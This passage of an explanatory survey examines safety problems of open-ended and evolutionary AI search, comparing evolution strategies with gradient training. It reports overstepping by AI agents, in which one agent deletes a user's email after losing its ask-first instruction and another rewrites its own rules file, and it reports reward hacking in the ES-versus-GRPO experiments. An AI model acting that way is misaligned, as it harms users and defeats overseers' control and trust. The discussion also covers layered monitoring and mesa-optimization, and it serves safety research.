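The proposal for "selective discovery" addresses the harder problem of finding good results without ever producing certain bad ones. In a MAP-Elites version, the researcher would mark some cells as wanted and others as forbidden, and the algorithm would have to find high-scoring candidates for the wanted cells without ever discovering one for a forbidden cell. In a simpler version, novelty search would have to collect as many behaviours as possible without testing a robot that hits a wall.

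Goal switching makes this difficult, because the best design in a wanted cell may have ancestors from forbidden ones. Suppose the best water pump evolved from a water cannon. A search that avoided all weapons might then take much longer to find the pump, or never find it. Measuring how much the restriction hinders the search would quantify the tension between creativity and control for a particular task.

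The paper also proposed testing transfer to the real world with few resources, by training POET's walkers in one simulator and then changing some of its physical constants. It called for automatic interpretation methods, because searching for new architectures could produce networks to which existing tools don't apply.

### Difficulty or kind

Shah reviewed the paper in *Alignment Newsletter #115* and was glad that people were studying the subject, but expected the work needed to be much the same as for general AI from deep reinforcement learning. "The differences I see are differences in difficulty", Shah wrote, not in which problems people have to solve. Shah most liked the suggestion to study how environments shape the agents trained in them, for example what makes agents averse to risk, because the answer would also be useful for ordinary reinforcement learning. One reader was inclined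 to agree with Shah and wondered whether open-ended search had any distinctive features.

Shah's view fits most of the evidence in the two papers, since reward hacking and goal misgeneralization can occur under either kind of training. Still, a difference in difficulty can decide whether a safety method is usable. If people can inspect only a hundred products, they can't check everything from a search that makes a million, even though the problem is the same in kind.

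Ivaxi Sheth, Jan Wehner and colleagues take the opposite view in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, presented at a 2025 workshop, and in *Position*, the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that open-ended systems pose qualitatively different problems, mainly because such systems have no fixed objective and keep producing novelty indefinitely. They are chiefly concerned with agents built on language models, so evolution is only part of the background.

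Their argument begins from a definition. Let E(s, t) be the error an observer should expect when predicting product t after seeing the first s products. A system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

- Novelty: for every s < t, there is a later u such that E(s, u) > E(s, t).
- Learnability: for every s < t < u, E(t, u) < E(s, u).

Suppose an inspector who has seen 100 robot designs predicts later ones, with an expected error of 2 for design 110 and 9 for design 500. Novelty requires this increase in error. Learnability requires the error to fall as the inspector studies more designs, so after the first 400, the expected error for design 500 might be 3. Sheth and colleagues conclude from the novelty condition that open-ended systems are intrinsically unpredictable, so a safety test of early products can't show that later ones are safe.

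That conclusion follows if the inspector stops looking. Under the second condition, an inspector who keeps looking gets better at predicting, so the definition supports continuous monitoring at least as much as alarm. Whether monitoring is enough depends on how quickly the inspector learns compared with how quickly dangerous products appear, and the definition specifies neither rate. Unpredictability is also different from harm. A program that composed ever stranger melodies could meet both conditions without endangering anyone, while one that proposed new biological agents could be dangerous very early.

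Sheth and colleagues also define a failure of safety certification, which occurs when an observer at time s estimates that one product's risk is acceptable and a later product's risk is too high. Both estimates use what the observer knows at time s, so an observer who already expects the later product to be dangerous can stop the run. The formula doesn't cover the more worrying case of a product that seems safe in advance and isn't.

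Their contrast with ordinary safety rests partly on the claim that a fixed reward makes a system more predictable, since high-reward behaviour is more likely than low-reward behaviour. But a fixed reward makes the score more predictable than the behaviour that earns it, as the walker tapping its foot for points illustrated. Fixed objectives therefore offer some predictability, and losing it looks more like Shah's difference of degree than a new type of problem.

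Their most distinctive argument is about alignment. Designers can at least compare a system's behaviour with an objective they specified, but there may be no single objective to compare it with when goals emerge from the interaction of agents, tools and changing environments. Each component could behave acceptably while the whole system moves toward something nobody wanted. The system's history is also hard to trace, because a small change early in a run can alter everything after it.

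*Position* supports these arguments with incidents involving OpenClaw, a software agent based on a language model. In one, the agent had instructions to ask before acting, but lost them when it condensed its working memory, and it began deleting a user's email. The user couldn't stop it remotely. In another, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and people noticed the resulting drift only two weeks later. Sheth and colleagues call such behaviour a precursor of open-endedness. The first incident is weak evidence about systems without objectives, because the agent was still pursuing a task it had been given when it lost a restriction. The second is more relevant, since the agent was changing its own rules. Neither incident involved evolutionary search.

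The proposed safeguards include layered oversight, in which a monitor that needs few resources checks every product and passes suspicious ones to reviewers that need more, and a limit on complexity that keeps products simple enough for people to understand. Another would limit how far a new product may depart from a reference point for safe behaviour. If the reference point moves with the latest approved product, many small steps can add up to a large and dangerous change, but if it stays fixed, the system may eventually run out of new things to make and stop being open-ended.

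Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that some people think current open-ended systems are too weak to need such precautions, or that control is futile. They also call for a safety benchmark designed for open-ended systems, arguing that existing benchmarks leave out continuous evolution and novelty. Ecoffet and colleagues had asked for benchmarks of this kind six years earlier.

### Clune's reasons for building it anyway

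By then Clune had moved from proposing AI-GAs to building them. He co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which came out of stealth on May 13, 2026. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) reported that the company was valued at $4.65 billion and had fewer than 30 staff. The company is betting that AI systems can study their own results and improve themselves without human help. In July, it agreed to a $410 million cloud computing deal to run its automated research system, according to Amazon (2026).

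In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune gives three reasons for his work. First, he says superintelligence could cure diseases, create abundance and spare the environment, and that these benefits outweigh the risks. Second, he believes humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should be among those who build it. Third, he says open-ended algorithms can make AI safer because they can search automatically for a model's surprising abilities and failures. He cites earlier projects of this kind by himself and others at the company, including Rainbow Teaming, which generates varied prompts to expose a model's weaknesses.

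The third reason has the most evidence, because such searches do find faults. But a group can use them to test other people's models without building a self-improving system, so they justify the testing more than they justify the company.

The argument from inevitability has become stronger since 2019, when Clune applied it on the condition that AI-GAs were the fastest path. It is about what others will do, and it leaves out the effect of joining them. A well-funded new company may make the technology safer, but may also make it arrive sooner, leaving less time for the safety research Clune wants. Which effect is larger depends on facts about the company and its competitors that the essay doesn't discuss.

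Clune writes that he has lost sleep over the question, and that Recursive will prioritize safety and increase its efforts as the technology becomes more powerful. In the essay, he names no test that a system must pass and no result that would make the company stop. Richard Socher, Recursive's chief executive, told Amazon that the company's advantage would compound as its research loops run autonomously. That is in some tension with the safeguards in the earlier papers, nearly all of which rely on people to watch or guide the search. People could still supervise the loops, but each pause for human approval would slow them down.

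### What each claim depends on

The question about distinctive features is easier to answer one claim at a time. The list below leaves out reward hacking, side effects and distributional shift in their general form because they also arise in gradient training. The property each claim mainly depends on is in brackets.

1. Random changes to the weights of a safe controller can make it unsafe, and the search has to run the changed controller to find out. (No gradients)
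2. A fitness score covers a whole run, so oversight methods that rely on rewards for individual steps may not carry over easily. (No gradients)
3. Designers can set only indirect incentives, which makes the results harder to steer. (No fixed objective)
4. Later products become harder to foresee, so early safety tests lose their value. (No fixed objective)
5. A search may be unable to reach useful results without also discovering dangerous ones. (No fixed objective)
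6. Where survival takes the place of a chosen task, competition may favour violent or deceptive agents. (No fixed objective, although competitive training with a fixed reward could do the same)
7. The agents that a search produces may pursue goals that differ from the search's own incentives. (An outer loop over learners)
8. The search may suddenly find a much more powerful learning algorithm. (An outer loop over learners)
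9. It may invent architectures that existing methods of interpretation can't handle. (An outer loop over learners)
10. A system that goes on learning or rewriting its own instructions may become unsafe after it has passed its tests. (An outer loop over learners, or any other system that keeps learning in use)
11. The search may create and discard large numbers of agents that can suffer. (An outer loop over learners)

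## Theory: where evolutionary search and gradient training coincide and where they part

Some of the risks just listed depend on evolutionary search working without gradients. But mathematical results show that two simple kinds of evolutionary search follow a gradient when their mutations are small, even though they never calculate it. This suggests that much of the safety research on gradient training applies to them too. The results don't cover large mutations, crossover, changes of structure or search without a fixed objective.

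### How closely evolution strategies follow the gradient

The update of an evolution strategy (ES) approaches the gradient as the noise shrinks and the number of copies grows. *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Clune and Stanley, 2017) measured how close it comes in practice. The comparison used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, because backpropagation can compute the exact gradient for any batch of labelled images, while reinforcement learning offers no exact gradient to compare against.

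Zhang and colleagues used a network with 3,274,634 weights. For each update, ES scored 10,000 noisy copies of the network on the same 50 images, with a noise scale of 0.002. They also computed the exact gradient for those images, without using it for training, and measured its correlation with the ES estimate across all the weights. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two pointed in the same direction.

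The correlation between the ES gradient estimates and the exact gradients averaged only 3.9%. Even so, ES reached 96.99% accuracy after 2,000 updates, compared with 98.69% for gradient training. Gradient training is noisy too, since the exact gradients for two random batches of 50 images had a correlation of only 39%.

To test whether ES was just gradient training with extra noise, the researchers added random noise to the exact gradient until it was as inaccurate as the ES estimate. Training with this noisy gradient produced nearly the same learning curve as ES. Even the small fluctuations matched, so they probably came from the images in each batch rather than the random noise.

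The substitute ran much faster than ES, so the researchers could use it to predict the results of longer runs. After 40,000 updates, accuracy was 98.39% with a correlation of 4%, 98.99% with 20% and 99.11% with the exact gradient. ES needed about 274,000 copies per update to reach a correlation of 20%, 27 times as many as for 4%. This is expected if the correlation grows with the square root of the number of copies.

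In this experiment, the score was deterministic and the noise added to the weights was tiny. Zhang and colleagues cautioned that noisy reinforcement learning tasks would probably need larger weight noise, which makes ES follow the gradient less closely.

The correlation is much lower when ES tunes a language model with 30 copies, because nearly all of each update is random sideways movement, as Dailey and colleagues calculated. ES and gradient training can therefore raise a score equally well but produce different networks. For example, if the score measures only arithmetic, the sideways movement might also change how the model answers medical questions, and a result about the average update can't rule this out.

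### A proof for mutation and selection

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a similar result for a search that keeps or rejects one mutation at a time. It starts with a single network and repeats two steps:

1. Add a random number with mean 0 and variance σ² to every weight.
2. If the loss U doesn't rise, keep the change. If it rises by ΔU, keep the change with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise undo it.

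The number β sets how strict the selection is. At β = 0 the search keeps every mutation, and as β grows it keeps fewer harmful ones.

Suppose there is one weight, the loss rises by 2 for every unit the weight increases, β is 1, and each mutation is equally likely to be 0.1 or −0.1. The search always keeps −0.1. It keeps 0.1, which raises the loss by 0.2, with probability e^(−0.2), or about 82%. The average change is therefore (−0.1 + 0.82 × 0.1)/2 = −0.009, so the weight tends to decrease, which lowers the loss, although the program never computes the slope.

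For small mutations, Whitelam and colleagues found that the average change per step is

−(βσ²/2)∇U

This is a step of gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. In the example, the formula gives a drift of −0.01, and the actual drift is about 9% smaller in magnitude. With mutations a tenth as large, the difference is 1%. If the search never accepts a higher loss, the average movement still points directly downhill, but its size no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

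The proof holds for any architecture, but it assumes that mutations are small and that the loss is a deterministic function of the weights alone. Whitelam and colleagues tested it by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. In a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, the average weights from 100 evolutionary runs were essentially the same as those from gradient descent. The match worsened with larger mutations and eventually broke down.

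Whitelam and colleagues conclude that where the correspondence holds, the two methods produce the same networks, which will generalize in the same way. If so, these networks would be equally prone to goal misgeneralization. But gradient descent matches the average of many evolutionary runs, whereas people use the network from one run. In a test with β = 1,000, the average followed gradient descent, but individual runs bore little resemblance to it.

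An average over runs can also differ from every individual run. If half the runs end with a weight of 1 and half with −1, the average is 0, which may describe a network that no run produced. The proof shows that small mutations cause no consistent deviation from the gradient, but not that any particular evolved network will behave like a gradient-trained one.

### Where the correspondence ends

Whitelam and colleagues exclude searches in which members of a population interact or the network's structure changes. Crossover is one such interaction, and it can change the weights in a way unrelated to the gradient at either parent. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, and the correct output is the input itself. Parents with weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both do this perfectly, so the gradient is zero at both. A child that inherits 1 from one parent and −1 from the other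 gives every answer the wrong sign.

The proof also doesn't cover changes to a network's structure. Before NEAT adds a unit, the unit's weights have no gradient because they don't exist yet. Once they exist, gradient training can adjust them like any others.

A search without a fixed objective has no single loss to descend. In novelty search, for example, the score for a given behaviour falls as the archive fills with similar ones. Gradient training can also optimize a changing objective, as it does in PAIRED, so the lack of a single fixed loss comes from the objective, not from the use of mutation.

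Evolutionary methods can also optimize a score that depends on several outputs together. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses ES for this reason. Its score depends on the relationship between a model's answer to a question and its separate answer to a question about its own knowledge. The paper argues that standard backpropagation can't optimize this relationship directly because it processes the two questions independently. However, gradient-based reinforcement learning could give both answers a shared reward, so the obstacle applies mainly to training on individual labelled examples.

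Evolutionary search scores only whole outcomes, which makes it harder to discourage a bad method that leads to a good result. But reinforcement learning for language models often scores only the finished answer too, so the lack of step-by-step feedback is a disadvantage of evolution only where designers would otherwise have used it.

### Survival of the flattest

With large mutations, evolutionary search tends to favour solutions that still work after random changes. Biologists call this survival of the flattest. A population on a broad plateau can outcompete one on a higher but narrower peak, because more of its offspring are about as fit as their parents.

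ES has the same preference because it maximizes the average score of its noisy copies. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) therefore distinguishes ES from methods that estimate the slope at the central weights by changing them very slightly.

This preference could prevent some reward hacking. Suppose a network has one weight and the noise scale is 1. An exploit earns a reward of 2 if the weight is within 0.1 of one value, and an honest solution far away earns 1 if the weight is within 3 of another. Other weights earn nothing. At the centre of each region, the average score of the copies is the reward times the chance that a copy stays inside the region. The table also includes a broader exploit.

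| Solution | Reward | Half-width | Copies that stay inside | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow exploit | 2 | 0.1 | 8.0% | 0.16 |
| Honest solution | 1 | 3 | 99.7% | 1.00 |
| Broad exploit | 2 | 3 | 99.7% | 1.99 |

A search that scored only the central weight would rank the narrow exploit above the honest solution. ES scores the honest solution about six times as high as the narrow exploit. But ES does not penalize the broad exploit in the same way, and scores it almost twice as high as the honest solution. A less broad exploit can also outscore the honest solution. At a half-width of about 0.67, half of the exploit's copies stay inside and its average score equals that of the honest solution, so any wider exploit scores higher.

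The protection also depends on the noise scale. If the scale falls from 1 to 0.05, about 95% of the copies stay inside the narrow exploit, and the exploit's average score rises to 1.91. The honest region's higher average score also makes no difference if ES starts in the exploit, too far from the honest region for any copy to reach it.

A genetic algorithm in which networks reproduce in proportion to their fitness also tends to select against narrow exploits. A network with the narrow exploit has twice as many offspring as an honest one, but only 8% of them inherit the exploit. Uber's genetic algorithm weakens this effect by copying its best network unchanged into each new generation, so a narrow exploit can survive even if no mutated offspring inherit it.

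Whether selection for robustness removes an exploit depends on how wide a range of weights produces it. A walker that exploits a simulator bug with a precisely timed kick to gain speed may lose the trick when its weights change slightly. The walker that taps its foot for points probably won't, because many slightly different movements would still touch the ground. Such selection may therefore remove fragile tricks but leave the simple ones that are easiest to learn.

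Gradient training can have the same preference if it is noisy enough. Whitelam and colleagues show that if their search runs for long enough with a finite β, the probability that it is at a given set of weights is proportional to e^(−βU), where U is the loss. Gradient descent with the matching amount of random noise has the same long-run distribution. If the loss is the negative of the reward, the narrow exploit's probability is proportional to 0.2 × e^(2β) and the honest solution's to 6 × e^β, where 0.2 and 6 are the full widths of the two regions. At β = 1, the honest solution is about 11 times as likely. At β = 5, the exploit is about five times as likely, because selection is strict enough for its higher reward to outweigh its narrower width.

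### Learned optimizers

Even if training finds a network that behaves well, that behaviour may not reveal the network's objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines mesa-optimization, the possibility Shah saw in Clune's proposal. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything.

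They argue that training selects networks by what they do, and different inner objectives can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose that, during training, pressing a button always turns on a lamp and nothing else does. A network that aims to press the button as often as possible and one that aims to light the lamp will behave identically, so they get the same score. If the button later stops working, the first may keep pressing it while the second looks for another switch.

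The argument doesn't depend on how training finds better networks, or on whether it scores them with a loss, a reward or a fitness function. Hubinger and colleagues explicitly include genetic algorithms among the local searches they have in mind. Replacing backpropagation with mutation therefore neither creates this problem nor solves it.

Their explanation of why training might produce an optimizer at all is just as general. Let P be the total effort available for training, N the number of different situations the network must handle, and x the amount of searching it does for itself in each. Building a network that can do this much searching costs f(x). Training divides the remaining effort among rules for the N situations, so the total effort that benefits each situation is

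(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With two situations, the best choice is x = 1, which raises the total from 500 to only 500.5. With 20 situations, the best choice is x = 10, which raises it from 50 to 55. The more varied the tasks, the more useful it is for the network to search for itself. A generator that trains one agent in increasingly varied environments would increase the pressure toward such search, whether it used evolution or, like PAIRED, gradients. Hubinger and colleagues describe the formula as a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

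The search method may still affect how easily such networks arise. A local search needs a path along which the score mostly keeps improving, but half of a planning algorithm may not improve the score. Novelty search and goal switching don't need steady improvement on one score, so they might find optimizers that gradient training would miss.

Compact genomes might matter too. Natural selection has to specify a brain through DNA, which holds much less information than the brain does. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel and suggest that it favours general methods, such as searching for a good action, over long lists of specific rules. HyperNEAT has a similar funnel because a small network determines all the weights of a large one. ES on a language model has none, since it can change every weight separately, as gradient training can.

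### What human evolution can show

Hubinger and colleagues used human evolution to illustrate their argument, but said they didn't expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny. Other writers have treated the analogy as evidence that training an AI for a goal may not produce an AI that pursues that goal, just as selection for reproduction produced people who use contraception.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steve Byrnes argued that this comparison matches the wrong processes. Byrnes instead compared evolution to engineers, the genome to the code they write, a lifetime of learning to a training run, and an adult to a trained model.

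Byrnes thought it unlikely that an automated search would design a general learning algorithm from scratch. If every candidate had to learn about the world for months before the search could score it, the search could test very few. Engineers would instead study each result and change the code themselves. Byrnes considered the argument weakest for a system that acquires knowledge in training and can then extend it without further changes to its weights. GPT-3 already had part of this ability. Language models now reason at length about unfamiliar problems, so this exception matters more than it did in 2021.

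Quintin Pope made a similar objection about values in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Evolution shaped how the brain learns and its reward signals, but people form their values during their lives. A person who grows up with contraception learns what to want in the modern world, rather than inheriting a goal fixed in the ancestral environment. Pope therefore treats ancestral and modern humans as the products of different training runs, not as one trained system in two environments.

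This is a good reason not to treat contraception as a straightforward case of goal misgeneralization. More broadly, though, selecting learners for one result can still produce learners that pursue another.

The essay's title refers to a predicted jump in AI abilities that outpaces the methods for keeping AI safe. Some people expect such a jump because human abilities grew much faster than evolution proceeds. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. In most species, almost all of that learning is lost when the animal dies. Once humans could pass on even one ten-thousandth of it through culture, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. AI developers already put most of their computation into one long training run, so Pope sees no similar waste that AI could suddenly overcome.

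*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls this account misleading about evolutionary history, particularly in its claim about learning being lost with each generation. Some animals do pass on what they learn, as songbirds do with their songs. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected instead that understanding the cause of a historical event is no reason to stop citing it. Excluding events because their causes are understood would rule out most arguments from historical comparison. Pope replied in the comments that he was rejecting two particular ways of arguing from evolution.

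Mowshowitz's point is fair, but a comparison is only as good as the similarity between the causes. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a task is closer to breeding than to natural selection. The tame foxes fit that description because the breeders chose the trait they wanted. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* denies that evolution set people a goal that they failed to learn. It suggests that human history may even be weak evidence for alignment that carries over to new conditions.

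Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who compare natural selection with gradient descent in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accept that the two processes differ greatly but don't find this reassuring. In an online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they point out that what natural selection produced had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA. A complete guide to when lying is advantageous wouldn't fit, so making some people genuinely care about honesty was a simpler way to make them seem trustworthy. Gradient descent adjusts every weight and can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, so this shortcut is less necessary.

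Another supplement, *Human Values Are Contingent*, offers a similar guess about empathy. Early humans could predict one another by using their own brains as a model, which may be why people wince when a rock lands on someone else's toe. An AI that learns about people from text doesn't start with a brain like theirs to use as a model.

These explanations are speculative, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that biologists are still exploring guesses about how such traits arose. But if the explanations are right, it matters which features of natural selection an AI system shares. Hubinger and colleagues expected compact encodings to favour simple stand-ins for the training objective. Genuine friendship may be one such stand-in, since it differs from maximizing descendants. Others could be harmful, so a compact genome might make an AI's goals simpler without making them good for people.

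### Evolution with an outer loop

The criticisms of the analogy apply less to a search over systems that keep learning. The table compares the features that Byrnes and Pope emphasize.

| | Human evolution | Gradient training or ES on final weights | Evolution of learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the search changes | Genes that shape a learning brain | The weights that control behaviour | Starting weights or learning rules |
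| When behaviour forms | During each lifetime | During the search | During each inner run |
| What happens to earlier learning | Mostly lost | Kept in the weights | Lost if each learner starts afresh |

Despite its name, ES on a language model is in the same column as gradient training. The analogy with natural evolution fits MAML-Baldwin, which evolves its starting weights, much better. It fits the original MAML equally well, even though that method uses gradients in both loops, because both methods have an outer loop over learners. A commenter on CuriousApe11's *Natural selection vs gradient descent* makes this connection by describing evolution as gradient descent over hyperparameters, the settings that govern learning.

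The fit is closest if the search also evolves the inner reward, much as natural selection produced hunger and pain. Suppose an outer loop scores delivery robots by the number of parcels they deliver, and evolves the reward signal each robot learns from. In every training town, the robots ring a doorbell at each delivery, so rewarding the sound of a doorbell works well. A robot that keeps learning in use might then discover that it can get more reward by ringing one bell all day, too late for the outer loop to select against this behavior.

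If people write the inner reward themselves, the search can't evolve such a stand-in, although the robot may still exploit a flaw in that reward. Unlike natural selection, designers can also inspect a learner partway through its run, stop it, or keep what it has learned.

Pope argues that repeating what happened in human evolution would require three conditions at once: an inner learner whose training objective leaves out human values, billions of times more optimization in the inner loop than in the outer loop, and no supervision of the inner loop. Existing systems are far from meeting the second condition. According to Pope, MAML's inner loop used only 10 to 40 times more computation than its outer loop, and later work achieved about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop. An AI-GA whose agents learned throughout long simulated lives could come much closer.

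A gradient-trained language model may also come closer to meeting these conditions if it does much of its thinking after training. In the discussion of Pope's essay, one commenter suggested that very long written reasoning comes close. Another replied that a model starts reasoning with some representation of human values, and that developers can train it on the content of its reasoning, whereas evolution can't write an animal's experiences into its genes. Developers lose the second advantage if they reward only the final answer.

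## Controlled experiments: the two kinds of training on the same task

In theory, an evolution strategy (ES) with small noise should behave much like gradient training, and one with larger noise should favour networks that tolerate random changes to their weights. Most controlled experiments testing this date from 2025 and 2026 and compare ES with GRPO, a gradient-based method, on language models of up to eight billion weights. The two methods often learn the task about equally well, but they differ more in what else they change in the model.

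### Tolerance of weight noise

The clearest support for the theory comes from the simulated humanoid. Lehman and colleagues trained ten networks of about 167,000 weights with each of three methods: ES, Uber's genetic algorithm, and TRPO, which is gradient-based. They took each network at a score of about 6,000, so the walkers were about equally good. They then made 1,000 noisy copies of each network, tested every copy 100 times, and divided the median copy's score by the original's to measure how much of its performance a typical copy kept.

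By this measure, the ES walkers were significantly more robust than both the TRPO walkers and the genetic algorithm's walkers. The TRPO walkers were in turn significantly more robust than the genetic algorithm's, even when the genetic algorithm's walkers faced noise only a ninth as large. Evolutionary search therefore doesn't always produce robust networks. The genetic algorithm had used small mutations because larger ones made its training unstable.

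The test suited ES because it used the same amount of noise that ES had used in training, while TRPO never adds noise to the weights. Lehman and colleagues left open whether such networks also cope better with other disturbances, such as noise in the environment. Qiu and colleagues expect models tuned with ES to resist adversarial attacks and to keep their behaviour better during later tuning. Random noise is a weak test of those predictions because it mostly moves a large network's weights in directions that hardly affect its behaviour. An attacker, by contrast, looks for the most damaging change, and later tuning pushes the weights in a consistent direction.

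Optimizing the average reward of the noisy copies can also leave the central network worse off. In a two-dimensional test problem, Lehman and colleagues surrounded a small area of zero reward with a ring of high reward. With large noise, ES moved its centre into the middle of the zero-reward area, because most of the copies then landed on the ring. People normally use the central network, so they need to test it separately from the copies.

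### Generalization without gradients

Some theorists think neural networks perform well on new data because gradient descent is biased toward simple solutions. If they are right, other search methods might find networks that fit the training data but generalize poorly. Chiang and colleagues tested this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023) by training small networks without gradients. One of their methods drew random weights until a network classified every training example correctly. On small training sets, where such methods are practical, the networks were about as accurate on new examples as gradient-trained ones.

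*Deep lifts* (2026) likewise argues that networks can generalize "even with the dumbest optimizer", and *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies the question theoretically. If the result holds for larger networks, we shouldn't expect evolved networks to generalize differently just because they were trained without gradients. However, we can learn little about a network's goal from its accuracy on new examples of the same kind, since the light-seeking warehouse robot would also do well in any new building with a bright dock.

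### Rewarding a model for short answers

GRPO has a language model write several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Backpropagation then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. To keep the model close to its original behaviour, developers often subtract a penalty of β times the KL divergence. The divergence measures how far the tuned model's output probabilities have moved from the original's, and is 0 if they haven't changed. If the original model gives each of two words a probability of 50% and the tuned model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

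Qiu and colleagues used both methods to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion weights, to answer questions more briefly. They rewarded brevity but not correctness, so short, wrong answers could still earn a high reward. The table shows averages and standard deviations over four runs with different random seeds, each lasting 1,000 iterations. It includes only settings with an average reward above 0.85.

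| Method | KL penalty (β) | Reward | KL divergence | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None |
| ES, noise scale 0.001 | None | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None |
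| ES, noise scale 0.0015 | None | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None |

In some GRPO runs with little or no penalty, the model learned to reply with nonsense symbols instead of words. A stronger penalty prevented this. The ES runs had no penalty, and none of them hacked the reward in this way.

This is the best direct evidence that ES is less prone to reward hacking, but the table covers only eight ES runs. If ES hacked this reward a quarter of the time, eight clean runs in a row would still occur about 10% of the time. The GRPO averages also leave out the hacked runs, so the first two rows understate GRPO's problems. However, the low KL divergence of ES depends on the noise scale. At the larger scale, it was about the same as for the unhacked GRPO runs without a penalty, although ES's reward was higher.

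Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The first is that ES favors solutions that tolerate noise. The second is that GRPO picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, whereas the noisy copies in ES always pick the most probable word. If the original model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering with a single stray symbol, GRPO will probably sample this answer at some point, reward it highly for brevity and make it more likely. Under ES, a copy gives this answer only if its weight changes have made the symbol the most probable choice. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, but repeating it with smaller and smaller weight noise would help, because a preference for noise tolerance should weaken as the noise shrinks.

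In their impact statement, Qiu and colleagues conclude that language models tuned with ES are less likely to lose the original model's ethical guardrails. But their experiment measured brevity and KL divergence, not whether the model still refused harmful requests. A model can also lose its refusals without hacking any reward, if training on an unrelated task weakens them. They add that ES would make it easier for non-experts to tune models, presumably including people who want to remove the guardrails.

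### An evolution strategy that hacked its reward

ES does sometimes lead to reward hacking, as in the self-knowledge experiments of *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. A model with 1.5 billion weights earned a reward only when its claim to know or not know an answer matched whether the answer it gave separately was correct. The model learned to reply "I don't know" to every factual question, which brought its accuracy close to zero. A model that answers nothing correctly can earn the full reward by always saying it doesn't know.

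Lowering the learning rate prevented the complete collapse, but accuracy still fell from 42.9% to 35.7%. Changing the reward worked better. The new reward gave one point for a correct answer and another for a matching claim, so a model that knew an answer could earn two points by giving it and claiming to know it, but only one by pretending not to know it. With this reward, accuracy stayed at 41.9%.

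Replying "I don't know" to everything may be the kind of broad exploit that ES doesn't protect against, since many different weight changes could produce it. A habit of producing one particular nonsense symbol may be more fragile, but nobody has measured how fragile either hack is.

With the better reward, the researchers also compared ES with gradient-based methods. They measured self-knowledge as

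d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is how often the model claims to know an answer when it answers correctly, and F is how often it does when it answers wrongly. The function z converts each rate to a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If H is 84% and F is 50%, d′ is about 1. d′ is 0 if the claims are unrelated to correctness.

| Method | d′, 1.5 billion weights | Accuracy | d′, 3 billion weights | Accuracy |
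|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.20 | 42.9% | 0.29 | 35.7% |
| PPO | 0.31 | 42.9% | 0.38 | 35.2% |
| GRPO | 0.70 | 42.8% | 0.87 | 35.0% |
| ES | 0.93 | 41.9% | 1.02 | 51.2% |

ES did best on both models, and on the larger one it also improved accuracy. But GRPO achieved about two-thirds of ES's gain in self-knowledge on the smaller model and four-fifths on the larger one, so gradient-based reinforcement learning can optimize this kind of score too.

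### Which method learns the task better

Most comparisons have used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target by combining given numbers, such as making 29 from 3, 5 and 8. Qiu and colleagues found that ES did better than PPO and several versions of GRPO on all seven models they tried. One model with three billion weights solved 60.5% of the puzzles after training with ES, compared with 43.8% after training with the best gradient method.

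Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two smaller models and added three sets of mathematics problems. They trained on 200 examples of each task and used the same ES program as Qiu and colleagues, with 30 noisy copies. The table shows the highest accuracy reached during training.

| Task | Qwen 1.5B, ES | Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | Llama 1B, ES | Llama 1B, GRPO |
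|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 53.0% | 56.4% | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| GSM8K | 77.4% | 80.4% | 55.2% | 53.8% |
| MATH | 59.1% | 63.2% | 32.2% | 35.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 15.2% | 18.2% | 5.6% | 5.9% |

GRPO beat ES in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by four points or less, but by 22 points on Countdown with the Llama model. The two groups got similar results for ES on that task, where Qiu and colleagues measured 16.8%. But Qiu and colleagues' best version of GRPO reached only 14.9%, even after a search for good settings. How well each group got GRPO to work therefore seems to explain much of the disagreement. This also matters for the claim about reward hacking, because a better version of GRPO might behave differently in those tests.

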